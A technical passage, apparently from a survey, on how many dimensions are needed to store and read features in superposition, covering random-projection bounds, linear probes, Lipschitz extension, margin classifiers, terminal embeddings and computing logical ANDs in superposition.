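The coherence μ gives the same scaling more directly. If kμ is at most η, no input with k active features can cause an error above η. Since μ is about √((4 ln m)/d) for random directions, meeting this condition requires about (4k² ln m)/η² dimensions.

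With random directions and matching probes, the factor k² is needed and doesn't come only from the union bound. Every feature has k others whose cosines with it are around √(2 ln(m/k)/d), and activating them together causes an error of about k times this. Keeping that error below η takes at least about 2k² ln(m/k)/η² dimensions.

These scalings were known before interpretability researchers needed them. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) review a method of computing with long random vectors that stores a set of symbols as the sum of their codewords. The method counts a symbol as part of the set if the inner product of its codeword with the sum exceeds half the codeword's squared length. This is the random-projection model with feature values of 0 and 1 and a threshold of ½.

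Thomas and colleagues show that every set of up to k symbols decodes correctly if the coherence is below 1/(2k). Meeting this bound with random codewords takes a number of dimensions quadratic in k, so k must be much smaller than √d, which they consider a significant practical limitation. If only one set, chosen in advance, has to decode correctly, a constant times k ln m dimensions are enough. Earlier authors had used the central limit theorem to reach this scaling, which is linear in k, and Thomas and colleagues prove it without relying on a limit.

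### The bound for a fixed input

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out the constants for a fixed input. Without noise, if

d ≥ (2k/η²) ln(2m/δ),

then all m readouts are within η of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof bounds the interference for one probe aᵢ at a time. The probe's inner products with the active directions are independent, and their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The interference is a weighted sum of at most k of these inner products, with no weight above 1 in absolute value, so it exceeds η with probability at most 2 exp(−dη²/(2k)). A union bound over the m probes gives the result. The proof needs no union bound over sets of features, because the set is fixed in advance.

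The theorem assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and that neither the set of active features nor their values depend on those directions. The values may depend on one another in any way, as long as none exceeds 1 in absolute value. This is more general than the result of Thomas and colleagues, where every active feature has the same value.

The theorem is about one input and a random matrix, but a network uses one matrix for many inputs. If the inputs come from a distribution that does not depend on the matrix, the theorem implies that with δ = 0.01, at most 1 percent of inputs have a wrong readout, averaged over draws of the matrix.

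We can also cover N inputs at once by replacing δ with δ/N, which adds only (2k/η²) ln N dimensions. For 50 active features and η = 0.5, covering a trillion inputs takes about 11,000 extra dimensions. A uniform guarantee needs many more dimensions because it has to hold even for inputs that someone picks after seeing the matrix.

Vompa compared the failure rates predicted by a Gaussian approximation of the interference with those observed in simulations. The simulations used up to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each setting. Each trial activated a random set of features with value 1. He left out settings with fewer than 100 failures because their rates would be too noisy. As failures became rarer, the predicted and observed rates converged. These tests support the approximation down to failure rates of 0.25 percent. The simulated directions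 were random, so the tests do not show whether the independence assumptions hold in a trained network.

If the activation vector also contains noise, the combined error from interference and noise must stay within η. Reserving half of η for noise quadruples the required width. The noise in each coordinate must also be at most of order η/√(log m), because one of the m probes is likely to pick up an unusually large amount of noise.

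Many language models rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. Vompa notes that this scales the signal and the interference by the same factor, so active features are no harder to separate from inactive ones. But each active feature's readout shrinks as more features become active, so the threshold has to shrink too.

Training adjusts the feature directions to the inputs, so it can violate the independence assumptions in ways that help or hurt the readout. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions are similar, each feature increases the other's readout, which helps when both are present. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap would wrongly increase the readout for "December". Vompa calls the connection between these results and how language models work speculative.

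### What any linear probes require

So far, the directions have been random and each probe has been equal to its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues ask how few dimensions are enough if we may choose both freely. Linear accessibility, the stronger of their two conditions, here means that there are probes b₁, …, bₘ such that

| ⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ − zᵢ | < η

for every feature i and every z with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. This is a uniform guarantee. If nonlinear decoding is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every such z exactly.

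Their upper bound comes from the coherence argument. They draw random signs, use each direction as its own probe and require all cosines to be below η/k. This works with probability at least 1 − δ if

d = (2k²/η²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

so a multiple of k² log m dimensions is enough for any fixed η.

Choosing better feature directions cannot remove the factor k² from a coherence argument. Once m is at least 2d, μ cannot fall below about 1/√(2d), so keeping kμ below η requires d to be at least of order k²/η², as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. This limit applies only to proofs that rely on coherence. Probes that differ from the feature directions might work even when those directions have large cosines with each other.

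The rank argument from the section on lower bounds shows that the quadratic growth also holds for such probes. The m × m matrix BᵀA has rank at most d, and its entries ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ measure how strongly feature j affects the probe for feature i. Each diagonal entry exceeds 1 − η, since otherwise the probe would misread an input with only feature i active.

In each row, the absolute values of the k largest off-diagonal entries must add up to less than η. Otherwise, an input could activate exactly those k features, with signs that make the errors add up to η or more. The remaining off-diagonal entries must therefore be smaller than η/k in absolute value. A matrix with such a large diagonal and such small entries elsewhere has rank at least about k²(1 − η)²/η² when m is much larger than this bound.

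Garg and colleagues bring in the logarithm of m as well. They prove that, for a constant that depends on η,

d ≥ c · (k²/log k) · log(m/k),

which is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of about log k. The proof assumes that d is below this value and constructs an input that some probe misreads:

1. Take any group of m/(4k + 1) features. The corresponding part of BᵀA has rank at most d, so by Alon's rank bound it must contain an off-diagonal entry larger than η/k. In other words, every group of this size contains two features that interfere.
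2. Draw a graph with the features as points and a line between any two that interfere. Since no group of this size is free of lines, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many lines in total.
3. With so many lines, some probe must receive interference above η/k from at least 2k features.
4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. Activating those k features together with value 1 produces an error above η.

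Applying Alon's bound to the whole matrix would guarantee only one large entry. The graph argument shows that some row has many large entries, which can add up.

The theorem requires η to be larger than √5 · k^1.5/√m. For k = 50 and η = 0.5, the number of features m must exceed 2.5 million. Garg and colleagues do not consider the condition very restrictive, since they are mainly interested in cases where k is at most of order log m. Shi and colleagues note that the bound is about the worst error over all sparse inputs, and that average accuracy over a particular distribution of inputs can behave differently.

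### Adding a bias and an activation function

After computing an inner product, a neuron in the next layer adds a bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Many features only have to be read as present or absent, so a readout error of 0.7 might be harmless if the readouts for the two cases never overlap.

Garg and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the lower bound for features with values 0 and 1. It requires only that, for each feature, a threshold separates the inputs that contain the feature from those that don't. For k below √m, the number of dimensions must again be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

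Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not change this. If the neuron's output is higher whenever the feature is present, the inner product is higher too, because an increasing function preserves order. Some threshold on the inner product would therefore separate the same inputs. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, a threshold of ½ identifies a single active feature as well as ReLU does.

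The result applies when a separate neuron reads each feature directly from the activation vector. It does not establish what several layers could do, or what a layer needs to compute functions of several features. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ such probes, far fewer than the number of features that probes could in principle read.

### Directions and probes can differ

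The "cat" and "happy" example had two correlated feature directions. Garg and colleagues also construct a more extreme case. All the feature directions are strongly correlated with one another, as are all the probes, and each probe is nearly orthogonal to its own feature's direction. Linear readout still works with a multiple of k² log m dimensions.

A simple version starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors u₁, …, uₘ and adds two dimensions. Every feature direction has the entry 3 in the first new dimension and 0 in the second, and every probe has 0 in the first and 3 in the second:

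aᵢ = (uᵢ, 3, 0) and bᵢ = (uᵢ, 0, 3).

The inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ is still ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, so the two extra dimensions do not change the readouts. But the cosine between any two feature directions is now about 0.9, and the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe is only 0.1. Someone who looked only at the feature directions might conclude that the features interfere badly.

This arrangement requires long vectors. Each probe here has length √10, so it can amplify noise in the activation vector by up to a factor of about three. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and probes have length at most 1, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least 1 − η. As η approaches zero, each feature's direction and probe become identical, and the directions of different features become orthogonal. The constraint is weak for moderate errors, since at η = 0.1 their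 bound allows two feature directions to have a cosine of about 0.55.

The distinction between probes and feature directions matters for sparse autoencoders, networks that interpretability researchers train to express an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for adding them back, and the two often differ. Garg and colleagues suggest that neither set has to be the "true" one, since one can correspond to the probes and the other to the feature directions.

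### An example with a million features

In this example, there are m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 50 are active at a time. Each feature has a value of 0 or 1, so a threshold of ½ identifies every feature correctly if all readout errors are below η = 0.5. The allowed failure probability is δ = 0.01.

For one fixed input, Vompa's condition gives 400 · ln(200,000,000), or about 7,600 dimensions. For all inputs at once, the condition of Garg and colleagues requires a coherence of at most 0.01 and gives about 645,000 dimensions. The first number is well below GPT-3's width of 12,288, while the second is more than 50 times that width. The gap grows in proportion to k:

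| Active features k | Sufficient for one fixed input | Sufficient for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 260 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 26,000 |
| 50 | 7,600 | 645,000 |
| 100 | 15,300 | 2.6 million |

With 100 active features, the condition for all inputs requires more dimensions than there are features, even though a million dimensions would be enough to store every feature without interference.

These are sufficient conditions, not estimates of how many features a model can store. For one fixed input, the condition is nearly the best possible for random directions. Using the Gaussian approximation instead of the tail bound lowers 7,600 only to about 6,600.

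The condition for all inputs overestimates the required number of dimensions by much more. Applying the union bound directly to all choices of 50 features and their signs, instead of first bounding the coherence, reduces the requirement from 645,000 dimensions to about 238,000. Random directions with matching probes cannot do much better, because below about 180,000 dimensions a typical feature has 50 others that can together shift its readout by more than 0.5.

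Carefully chosen directions need far fewer dimensions. The Reed–Solomon construction, with a field of 211 elements and polynomials of degree at most 2, gives 9.4 million directions in 211² = 44,521 dimensions. Its coherence is 2/211, so 50 active features cause an error of at most 100/211, or about 0.47, on any input. The simple rank argument shows that no choice of directions and linear probes can work for all inputs with fewer than about 2,500 dimensions. The known explicit bounds therefore do not rule out a design that handles every input in 7,600 dimensions, the number that random directions need for a single input.

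The number of features that can be read also depends on what counts as reading one. In 7,600 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.08, which a threshold of ½ easily removes. But the same readouts would score very poorly on the share of variance they explain. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, no linear readout can explain more than a fraction d/m of the total variance, which is less than 1 percent here. Each feature is active in only one of 20,000 inputs on average, so its variance is tiny, while the interference affects nearly every input. The score can therefore be low even when a threshold would identify almost every feature correctly.

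## What does the lemma guarantee about a nonlinear readout?

For any list of n inputs and any function on them, the lemma guarantees that some readout of the projected vectors matches the function on those inputs and is only slightly steeper than the original. This readout may be just a lookup table, and it can be wrong on other inputs. Stronger guarantees hold for some functions, such as linear classifiers with a wide margin. But when a function depends on small differences between distances, a projection can satisfy the lemma and still lose nearly all the relevant information.

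### A readout exists for every function on the list

Let g be a function that assigns a number to each of n points. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest value of |g(x) − g(y)|/‖x − y‖ over all pairs, so it measures how steep g is. Suppose the matrix R preserves all squared distances between the points to within ε. Then some function h on the d-dimensional space satisfies h(Rx) = g(x) for every listed point and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/√(1 − ε). The proof takes three steps:

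1. R sends different listed points to different places, so we can define h(Rx) = g(x) on the projected points.
2. For any two listed points, |h(Rx) − h(Ry)| = |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ ≤ (L/√(1 − ε)) ‖Rx − Ry‖.
3. By the Lipschitz extension theorem, h extends from these n places to the whole d-dimensional space with the same constant.

For functions with a single number as output, the extension has an explicit formula. Writing L′ for L/√(1 − ε), it is

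h(p) = the smallest value of g(x) + L′‖p − Rx‖ over all listed points x.

At ε = 0.1, h is at most 5.4 percent steeper than g. For functions with several outputs, Kirszbraun's theorem gives the same result. Johnson and Lindenstrauss lost a factor of √(log n) in their extension theorem because their points came from a general metric space, but this loss does not occur between Euclidean spaces.

This result is useful because it bounds the readout's steepness, so an error of length r in the activation vector changes the readout by at most L′r. A projection onto a random line also sends n points to n different numbers with probability 1, so a readout exists there too, but it may have to be so steep that even slight noise makes it useless.

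The argument covers very long lists, such as every input with exactly 50 active features out of a million, each with value 1. There are more than 10²³⁵ such inputs, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 542. Only the lower tail bound matters, because the proof needs only that R does not shrink distances too much. At ε = 0.75, about 7,700 dimensions are enough, and the readout is at most twice as steep as g. Two different inputs are at least √2 apart, so for a yes-or-no question with answers 1 and 0, L is at most 0.71 and L′ at most 1.41. The activation vector has length about 7, and an error of length 0.35 in it therefore cannot push the readout past ½. Linear probes that work for all these inputs need 645,000 dimensions by the coherence condition of Garg and colleagues.

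### What the extension theorem leaves open

The explicit formula compares the activation vector with every point on the list, which is impossible for 10²³⁵ points. Most functions cannot be computed by a much smaller network. There are 2ⁿ yes-or-no functions on n inputs, but a network of fixed design with W 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16W) functions, so most need at least about n/16 weights. Far smaller networks can compute some functions, but the extension theorem does not help find those networks.

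The theorem also guarantees little about inputs outside the list. Suppose a new input x lies at distance r from a listed point x₀. The original function changes by at most Lr between them, assuming it has the same Lipschitz constant there. The readout changes by at most L′‖R(x − x₀)‖, which is about L′r if we fixed x before drawing the matrix. In the example with 50 active features, replacing one feature with another moves an input by √2. The two bounds add up to about 3, which is too large to be useful when the correct answer is 0 or 1.

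If L is large, even the guarantee on the list has little value. Suppose features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the readout must indicate whether feature 1 exceeds ½. If the list contains two inputs that differ only in this feature, with values 0.49 and 0.51, L is at least 50. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers errors in the activation vector only up to length 0.0095. Noise of 0.001 in each of 4,096 coordinates has length 0.064, which is well over that limit.

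### Functions of distances and inner products

For some functions, the lemma also shows how to build the readout. Freksen gives the example of k-means clustering, which divides points into groups to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its group. This sum depends only on the squared distances between points in the same group. A projection that preserves every squared distance to within ε therefore preserves the sum for every grouping to within ε, so we can search for a good grouping in the smaller space.

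Something similar holds for weighted sums of squared inner products with reference points x₁, …, xₙ,

g(x) = α₁⟨x₁, x⟩² + … + αₙ⟨xₙ, x⟩².

We can replace each ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ by ⟨Rxᵢ, Rx⟩. For vectors of length 1, each inner product changes by at most ε and its square by at most 2ε + ε². The readout is then a network with one hidden neuron per reference point, and its error is at most (2ε + ε²) times the sum of the |αᵢ|. This works for any x fixed before we draw R, including one that is not a reference point. But if the weights αᵢ are large and partly cancel, the error bound can exceed g itself.

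### Classes separated by a margin

Random projection preserves a linear classifier particularly well when its margin is wide. In *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, Blum (2006) defines two classes as having margin γ if there is a unit vector w whose cosine with x, ⟨w, x⟩/‖x‖, is at least γ for every point x in one class and at most −γ for every point x in the other. Blum credits the use of the lemma in learning theory to Arriaga and Vempala, who published the full version of their work as *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (2006).

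The proof projects w together with the points. If R changes each inner product ⟨w, x⟩ by at most (γ/2)‖x‖, then ⟨Rw, Rx⟩ has the same sign as ⟨w, x⟩ and is at least (γ/2)‖x‖ in absolute value. So Rw separates the projected classes with roughly half the original margin. Setting ε = γ/2 in the lemma shows that a constant times (log n)/γ² dimensions are enough.

The constant for preserving only the signs comes from splitting a point x of length 1, with ⟨w, x⟩ = γ, into γw and a part orthogonal to w. After a Gaussian projection R to d dimensions, γw contributes γ‖Rw‖² to the inner product with Rw, and the orthogonal part adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most ‖Rw‖/√d. Since ‖Rw‖ is close to 1, the sign is wrong with probability at most about exp(−dγ²/2), so about 2 ln n/γ² dimensions are enough for n points.

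One advantage of this result over the extension theorem is that it comes with a practical way to find the readout. The perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on any sequence of examples with margin γ. Halving the margin raises this limit only to 4/γ².

The other limitation is that the guarantee doesn't cover new inputs. Blum gives a version for examples drawn from a probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, a projection into a constant times log(1/(pδ))/γ² dimensions keeps the classes separable at margin γ/2, except for a fraction p of the distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the number of points. Blum concludes that a problem with margin γ is, in this sense, only about 1/γ²-dimensional.

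Even a single dimension preserves some information about the classes. Blum shows that a random plane through the origin has an error rate of at most ½ − γ/4 with probability at least proportional to γ. One can find such planes by trial and error, then use boosting to combine many of these weak classifiers into an accurate one.

### A conjunction with a small margin

A linear classifier can decide whether two particular features are both active, but its margin is small when many other features are active. Suppose k features are active, each with value 1. The sum z₁ + z₂ is 2 if both features are active and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 always gives the right answer.

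Blum's definition requires a plane through the origin, so we add a constant entry c to every input in place of the threshold. The vector (1, 1, 0, …, 0, −1.5/c) then has inner product ½ with any input that contains both features and at most −½ with any other. Its length is √(2 + 2.25/c²), and every input has length √(k + c²). The product of these lengths is smallest when c² = 1.5√(k/2), which gives a margin of

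γ = ½ / (√(2k) + 1.5).

With k = 50 active features, the margin γ is 0.043, and 2 ln n/γ² is about 12,200 dimensions for n = 100,000 inputs. By the same calculation, a conjunction of r features has margin ½/(√(rk) + r − ½). For r = 10, the margin falls to 0.016 and the condition requires about 93,500 dimensions.

These numbers shrink somewhat if the readout neuron has its own bias, because the constant then does not have to pass through the projection. The condition becomes about 8rk ln n dimensions, which is 9,200 for two features and 46,000 for ten. The numbers don't shrink further because the readout still adds up the interference from all r features before applying a threshold.

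A readout with a hidden layer can remove the interference earlier. Ten neurons each decide whether one of the ten features is present, and another neuron checks whether all ten are active. About 8k ln(10n), or 5,500, dimensions are enough for all ten decisions to be right on all 100,000 inputs. That is about an eighth of the number that the condition for a single linear classifier requires for this conjunction.

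### Classes that no plane separates

The margin result does not apply to exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two features is active, because no plane separates the true cases from the false ones. If the product z₁z₂ were also a feature, a plane could separate them, since z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ is 1 when exactly one of the two features is active and 0 otherwise.

Kernel methods generalize this idea. They replace x with a much longer vector φ(x), which may contain many such products, and look for a separating plane in that larger space. A kernel K(x, y) gives the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ without computing the long vectors. If the classes have margin γ in the larger space, a random projection of φ(x) preserves their separation in about log n/γ² dimensions. This result requires the products to be in φ(x) before the projection, and does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover them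 from a projection of x alone.

Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2006), in *Kernels as features*, show how to obtain a short list of useful features without ever writing out φ(x). According to Blum, their simplest method draws d unlabelled examples x₁, …, x_d from the data and represents each input by the list K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_d). If

d ≥ (8/p)(1/γ² + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, some plane in this new space separates the classes with an error rate of at most p. Unlike a random projection, this map depends on the data. Blum notes that when one can only query the kernel, no efficient method works for every kernel without access to examples.

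### Inputs chosen after the matrix

The guarantees for new inputs fail if someone chooses the inputs with knowledge of R. If v is a nonzero vector that R sends to zero, no readout, however complicated, can distinguish x from x + v.

Such a v can consist almost entirely of one feature. For example, with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, v could be the part of the first basis vector e₁ that lies in the null space of R, the set of all vectors that R sends to zero. The null space has about 96 percent of the 100,000 input dimensions, so v₁ is typically about 0.96, while the other entries are only about 0.0006 in size. Adding v to an input raises the first feature by about 0.96 and barely changes the others, while the activation vector stays exactly the same.

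This attack has to change nearly all the features. If R is Gaussian, any 4,096 of its columns are linearly independent with probability 1, so every nonzero vector in the null space has at least 4,097 nonzero entries. Two different inputs with at most 2,048 active features each therefore never have the same activation vector. Their activation vectors can still be very close, so reading every sparse input reliably requires a uniform guarantee.

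The same problem arises in nearest-neighbour search, where a program stores n points and later looks for the one closest to a query. Narayanan and Nelson (2018), in *Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space*, point out that the program can check in advance whether a random projection preserves the distances between the stored points. For each later query, there is still some risk that the projection distorts its distance to a stored point.

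### Keeping distances to every possible input

A terminal embedding removes this risk because it preserves the distance from each of n fixed points to every point in the space, including points that someone chooses after seeing the embedding. No linear map into fewer dimensions can do this, because it would send each fixed point x and some other point x + v to the same place.

A nonlinear map can exactly preserve the distance from every point in space to each of a set of fixed points. Suppose the fixed points lie on a line in three-dimensional space. The map sends each point to two numbers, its position along the line and its distance from the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, these two numbers determine its distance to each fixed point. All points on a circle around the line map to the same place, which is allowed because they have the same distances to the fixed points. For n fixed points,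 the same construction works with n output dimensions.

Narayanan and Nelson prove that a constant times ε⁻² log n dimensions are enough if each distance may change by up to a fraction ε, as in the lemma itself. They map the fixed points with a random matrix R and add one coordinate, which is zero for all of these points. They must then choose where to put a new point u.

An earlier construction by Elkin, Filtser and Neiman puts u directly above the image of its nearest fixed point, at a height equal to u's distance from that fixed point. This can cause large errors. With fixed points −1, 0 and 2 on a line and R equal to the identity, the construction can send the point 1 to (0, 1). The distance to −1 then shrinks from 2 to √2, and the distance to 2 grows from 1 to √5.

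Narayanan and Nelson also move the new point sideways. Let x₀ be the fixed point nearest to u. They look for a vector u′ in the projected space, no longer than u − x₀, such that for every fixed point xᵢ

⟨u′, R(xᵢ − x₀)⟩ is within ε‖u − x₀‖‖xᵢ − x₀‖ of ⟨u − x₀, xᵢ − x₀⟩.

They then send u to

( Rx₀ + u′, √(‖u − x₀‖² − ‖u′‖²) ).

The last coordinate preserves the distance from u to x₀ exactly. For any other fixed point, the squared distance to u also depends on ‖xᵢ − x₀‖² and on the inner product above, and the map preserves both well enough. In the example, u′ = 1 correctly sends the point 1 to (1, 0).

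It is not obvious that one vector u′ can satisfy all n conditions at once. Narayanan and Nelson first show that R changes the length of P by at most ε, where P is any weighted average of the normalised differences between fixed points and their negatives. There are infinitely many of these averages, but their set has the same Gaussian width as the differences alone, so log n still determines the dimension. For any given weighting of the conditions, a suitable u′ then points in the direction of RP, where P is the average with those weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some single u′ works for all weightings, and therefore satisfies every condition.

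A terminal embedding lets one approximate, for every possible input, any function that changes smoothly with the distances to the fixed points. But this does not strengthen the lemma's guarantee for a network that stores features linearly. Computing u′ requires the original input and all the fixed points, and Narayanan and Nelson use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find it for each new input. A network that encoded its features this way would violate the linear representation hypothesis. Storing the map also takes a lot of space. *Space Complexity of Euclidean Clustering* (a 2024 paper) proves that the space needed is at least proportional to nD, as one might expect, since one can approximately recover the original points from the map. The guarantee also does not cover the distance between two new points.

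### When a projection loses the order of distances

A relative error of 10 percent is harmless if distances differ by a factor of two, but not if they differ by 1 percent. In *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, a September preprint, Sao (2026) calculates what random projection preserves when the points come from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which spreads equally in every direction. In high dimensions, all distances between such points are nearly the same.

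Take points in D = 100,000 dimensions and project them onto a random subspace of d = 1,000 dimensions. The squared distance between two points is proportional to a chi-square variable with D degrees of freedom, so its standard deviation is √(2/D) of its mean, or about 0.45 percent. The projection adds an error of about √(2/d), or 4.5 percent. The noise is thus ten times as large as the differences between the true distances. The correlation between true and projected squared distances is

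√(d/D) = 0.1.

The same result follows if we rotate the space so that the projection keeps the first 1,000 coordinates. The full squared distance is a sum of 100,000 independent terms, and the projection keeps 1,000 of them. The remaining 99,000 are independent of the readout's input.

For the same reason, a more complicated readout does not help. Sao uses a theorem by Dembo, Kagan and Shepp to show that no readout of two projected points, linear or nonlinear, can explain more than a fraction d/D of the variance in any function of the distance between the original points. In this example, d/D is 1 percent. The limit holds for every linear map into d dimensions, including ones chosen to suit the distribution.

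Projection therefore also makes distance rankings unreliable. The projected distances correctly identify which of two points is closer to a third with probability about ½ + √(d/D)/π, or 53 percent. With more candidates, the nearest point after projection is the true nearest neighbour only slightly more often than chance. In a simulation with eight candidates, 10,000 original dimensions and 20 projected ones, the two matched in 13.7 percent of trials, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

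Yet the projection satisfies the lemma. For 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the explicit bound guarantees ε = 0.26. An error of this size can reverse the order of two squared distances unless they differ by more than 26 percent of their sum, and here they typically differ by about 0.3 percent of it. An ε small enough to guarantee that their order is preserved would require more dimensions than the original 100,000.

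Sao constructs a map that satisfies the lemma's inequality without keeping any information about the positions of the points. It replaces each point with a new random Gaussian point in d dimensions. The original distances are all nearly equal, and so are the new ones, so after scaling, each new distance is close to the original. For 100 points, with D = 8,192, d = 1,024 and ε = 0.2, this replacement satisfied the inequality in 28 of 30 trials, while random projections satisfied it in all 30.

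The Lipschitz extension argument also applies to these replacement points, since it uses only the distances on the list. Any function on the 100 original points therefore has a readout from the 100 random ones that is barely steeper than the function itself. Here the readout can only be a lookup table that maps each random point to a stored answer. This does not contradict the 1 percent limit, which applies to readouts designed using the map and the distribution but not the specific points they will receive.

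### How far the Gaussian result carries over

Isotropic Gaussian points are an extreme case because the distances between them vary so little. For a Gaussian with more variance in some directions than others, Sao replaces D in the formula for the spread with an effective rank, which is small when a few directions account for most of the variance. If the effective rank is 100, squared distances vary by about 14 percent. A random projection to 1,000 dimensions still adds 4.5 percent noise, so the correlation between true and projected squared distances rises to about 0.95.

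Sao also cautions that the exact constants may not hold for other distributions, and leaves open the theory for non-Gaussian data and for growing numbers of neighbours. However, the condition under which a relative error can reverse a comparison does not depend on the distribution. Methods that target large-scale structure, such as regression or finding a few dominant directions, do not rely on the small differences that the projection loses.

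Whether a random projection preserves the order of two distances between sparse feature vectors depends on how much the distances differ. Suppose every input has 50 active features with value 1, and a Gaussian matrix projects the inputs into 4,096 dimensions. Two inputs that share j features have a squared distance of 100 − 2j. If one input shares a single feature with a given input and another shares none, their true squared distances from it differ by 2. The projection adds noise to this difference with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the more similar input is still the closer one only about 77 percent of the time. If the more similar input shares 25 features instead, the difference is 50, or about 21 standard deviations, and the projection almost never reverses the order.

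## Can a network compute on features stored as random directions?

Yes, but a layer can compute far fewer new features than it can store. For a fixed number of active features, the width a network needs to store m features grows like log m. To compute M functions of those features, such as the logical ANDs of M chosen pairs, the width must grow at least like √(M log M), and the best known construction comes close to this. A network with several layers also has to keep removing the noise that interference creates. A few small trained networks appear to compute in superposition, but so far only with a single layer of neurons.

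### Why computing is harder than storing

The results on linear readout allow a separate probe for each feature, but a layer of width d has only d neurons to act as probes. If the layer has to compute more than d new features, those features must share neurons. The layer's output must also hold the features in superposition with little enough interference that the next layer can read them.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, therefore say that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. The usual test case is the logical AND. Recalling a fact often requires an AND, since "Michael" and "Jordan" together mean something that neither name means alone. For this reason, *Computation in Superposition*, a post about handcrafted models, uses recognising valid pairs of first and last names as its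 task.

### The AND of two noisy features

If x₁ and x₂ are exactly 0 or 1, a single neuron computes their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). In superposition, the neuron instead receives estimates of the two values, with a combined error e from interference. The table compares its output for a small e with that of a second neuron, which has a bias of −1.5 and whose output we double.

| Active inputs | Correct output | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) |
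|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | e if e is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 if e is below ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 + e | 1 + 2e |

A bias of −1 removes the noise only when neither input is active. When one input is active, the neuron is exactly at its threshold, so any positive error passes through. With 50 of 100,000 features active, almost five million pairs have exactly one active member, compared with 1,225 pairs that have two.

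In 4,096 dimensions, the combined error for such a pair is typically about 0.16, so half of the five million neurons would output noise. A bias of −1.5 cuts that to about 3,200 neurons but doubles the error when both inputs are active.

To remove the noise in that case too, the network needs a function that is flat near 1 as well as near 0. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) builds one from two ReLU layers. The first layer computes y = ReLU(x − ¼), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is exactly 0 for x below ¼ and exactly 1 for x above ¾.

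This thresholding must act on the d neurons, because thresholding each of the m features separately would take m neurons. The noise therefore has to be small in every neuron, and each neuron collects noise from many features at once.

### All pairs at once

With one neuron per AND, computing all pairs of m features would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, share neurons between pairs instead:

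1. Connect each neuron to each feature with probability (log² m)/√d, using a weight of 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1.
2. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all neurons that connect to both.

A neuron now responds only if at least two of the features it connects to are active. When only the two features of a pair are active, every neuron connected to both outputs 1, so the average over those neurons is also 1. When only one of the pair is active, a shared neuron gives a wrong output only if it also connects to another active feature, which is rare in a wide layer. If each input feature has its own coordinate, a width that grows like a power of log m is enough.

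Computation is harder when the inputs are in superposition. Ignoring logarithms and taking k as fixed, each neuron sums estimates of about m/√d features, each with an error of about 1/√d. These errors add like a random walk, to about √m/d^(3/4), so d must be at least about m^(2/3) to keep the total small. The paper's abstract gives this exponent, but the corresponding theorem gives √m, which this sparse construction does not seem to reach.

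These results are asymptotic, and their logarithmic factors can be large at realistic network sizes. For m = 100,000, log⁴ m is about 17,600 (using natural logarithms). Taken literally, the recipe would have each pair of features share that many neurons, but a layer of width 4,096 doesn't have that many.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights already lets linear probes read the AND of every pair of features. The probe for a pair adds the outputs of neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both features are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the first group has larger outputs after the ReLU.

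A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses the concept the probe detects. The paper suggests that this could explain why Marks, in an earlier study, could probe language models for arbitrary exclusive-ors of two concepts.

### A limit from counting parameters

The probes for all these ANDs are outside the network. Adler and Shavit study a stricter problem, in which the inputs, the neurons and the outputs must all be in superposition.

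The lower bound comes from counting functions. Suppose a network has to compute the ANDs of M given pairs and deliver each one to a specified output position. There are M! ways to assign the ANDs to positions, and each gives a different function. A single architecture that can compute all of these functions needs a different parameter setting for each, so almost all of the settings take at least about log₂(M!) bits to describe, which is of order M log M.

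If the network has a constant number of d × d weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, it can hold only a constant times d² bits. Hence

d ≥ c · √(M log M)

for some constant c. The bound holds for any activation function, and even if the network gives wrong outputs on a fixed fraction of inputs below one half. It doesn't contradict the much smaller widths for all pairwise ANDs, because there the information about which AND belongs to which output is in the external probes.

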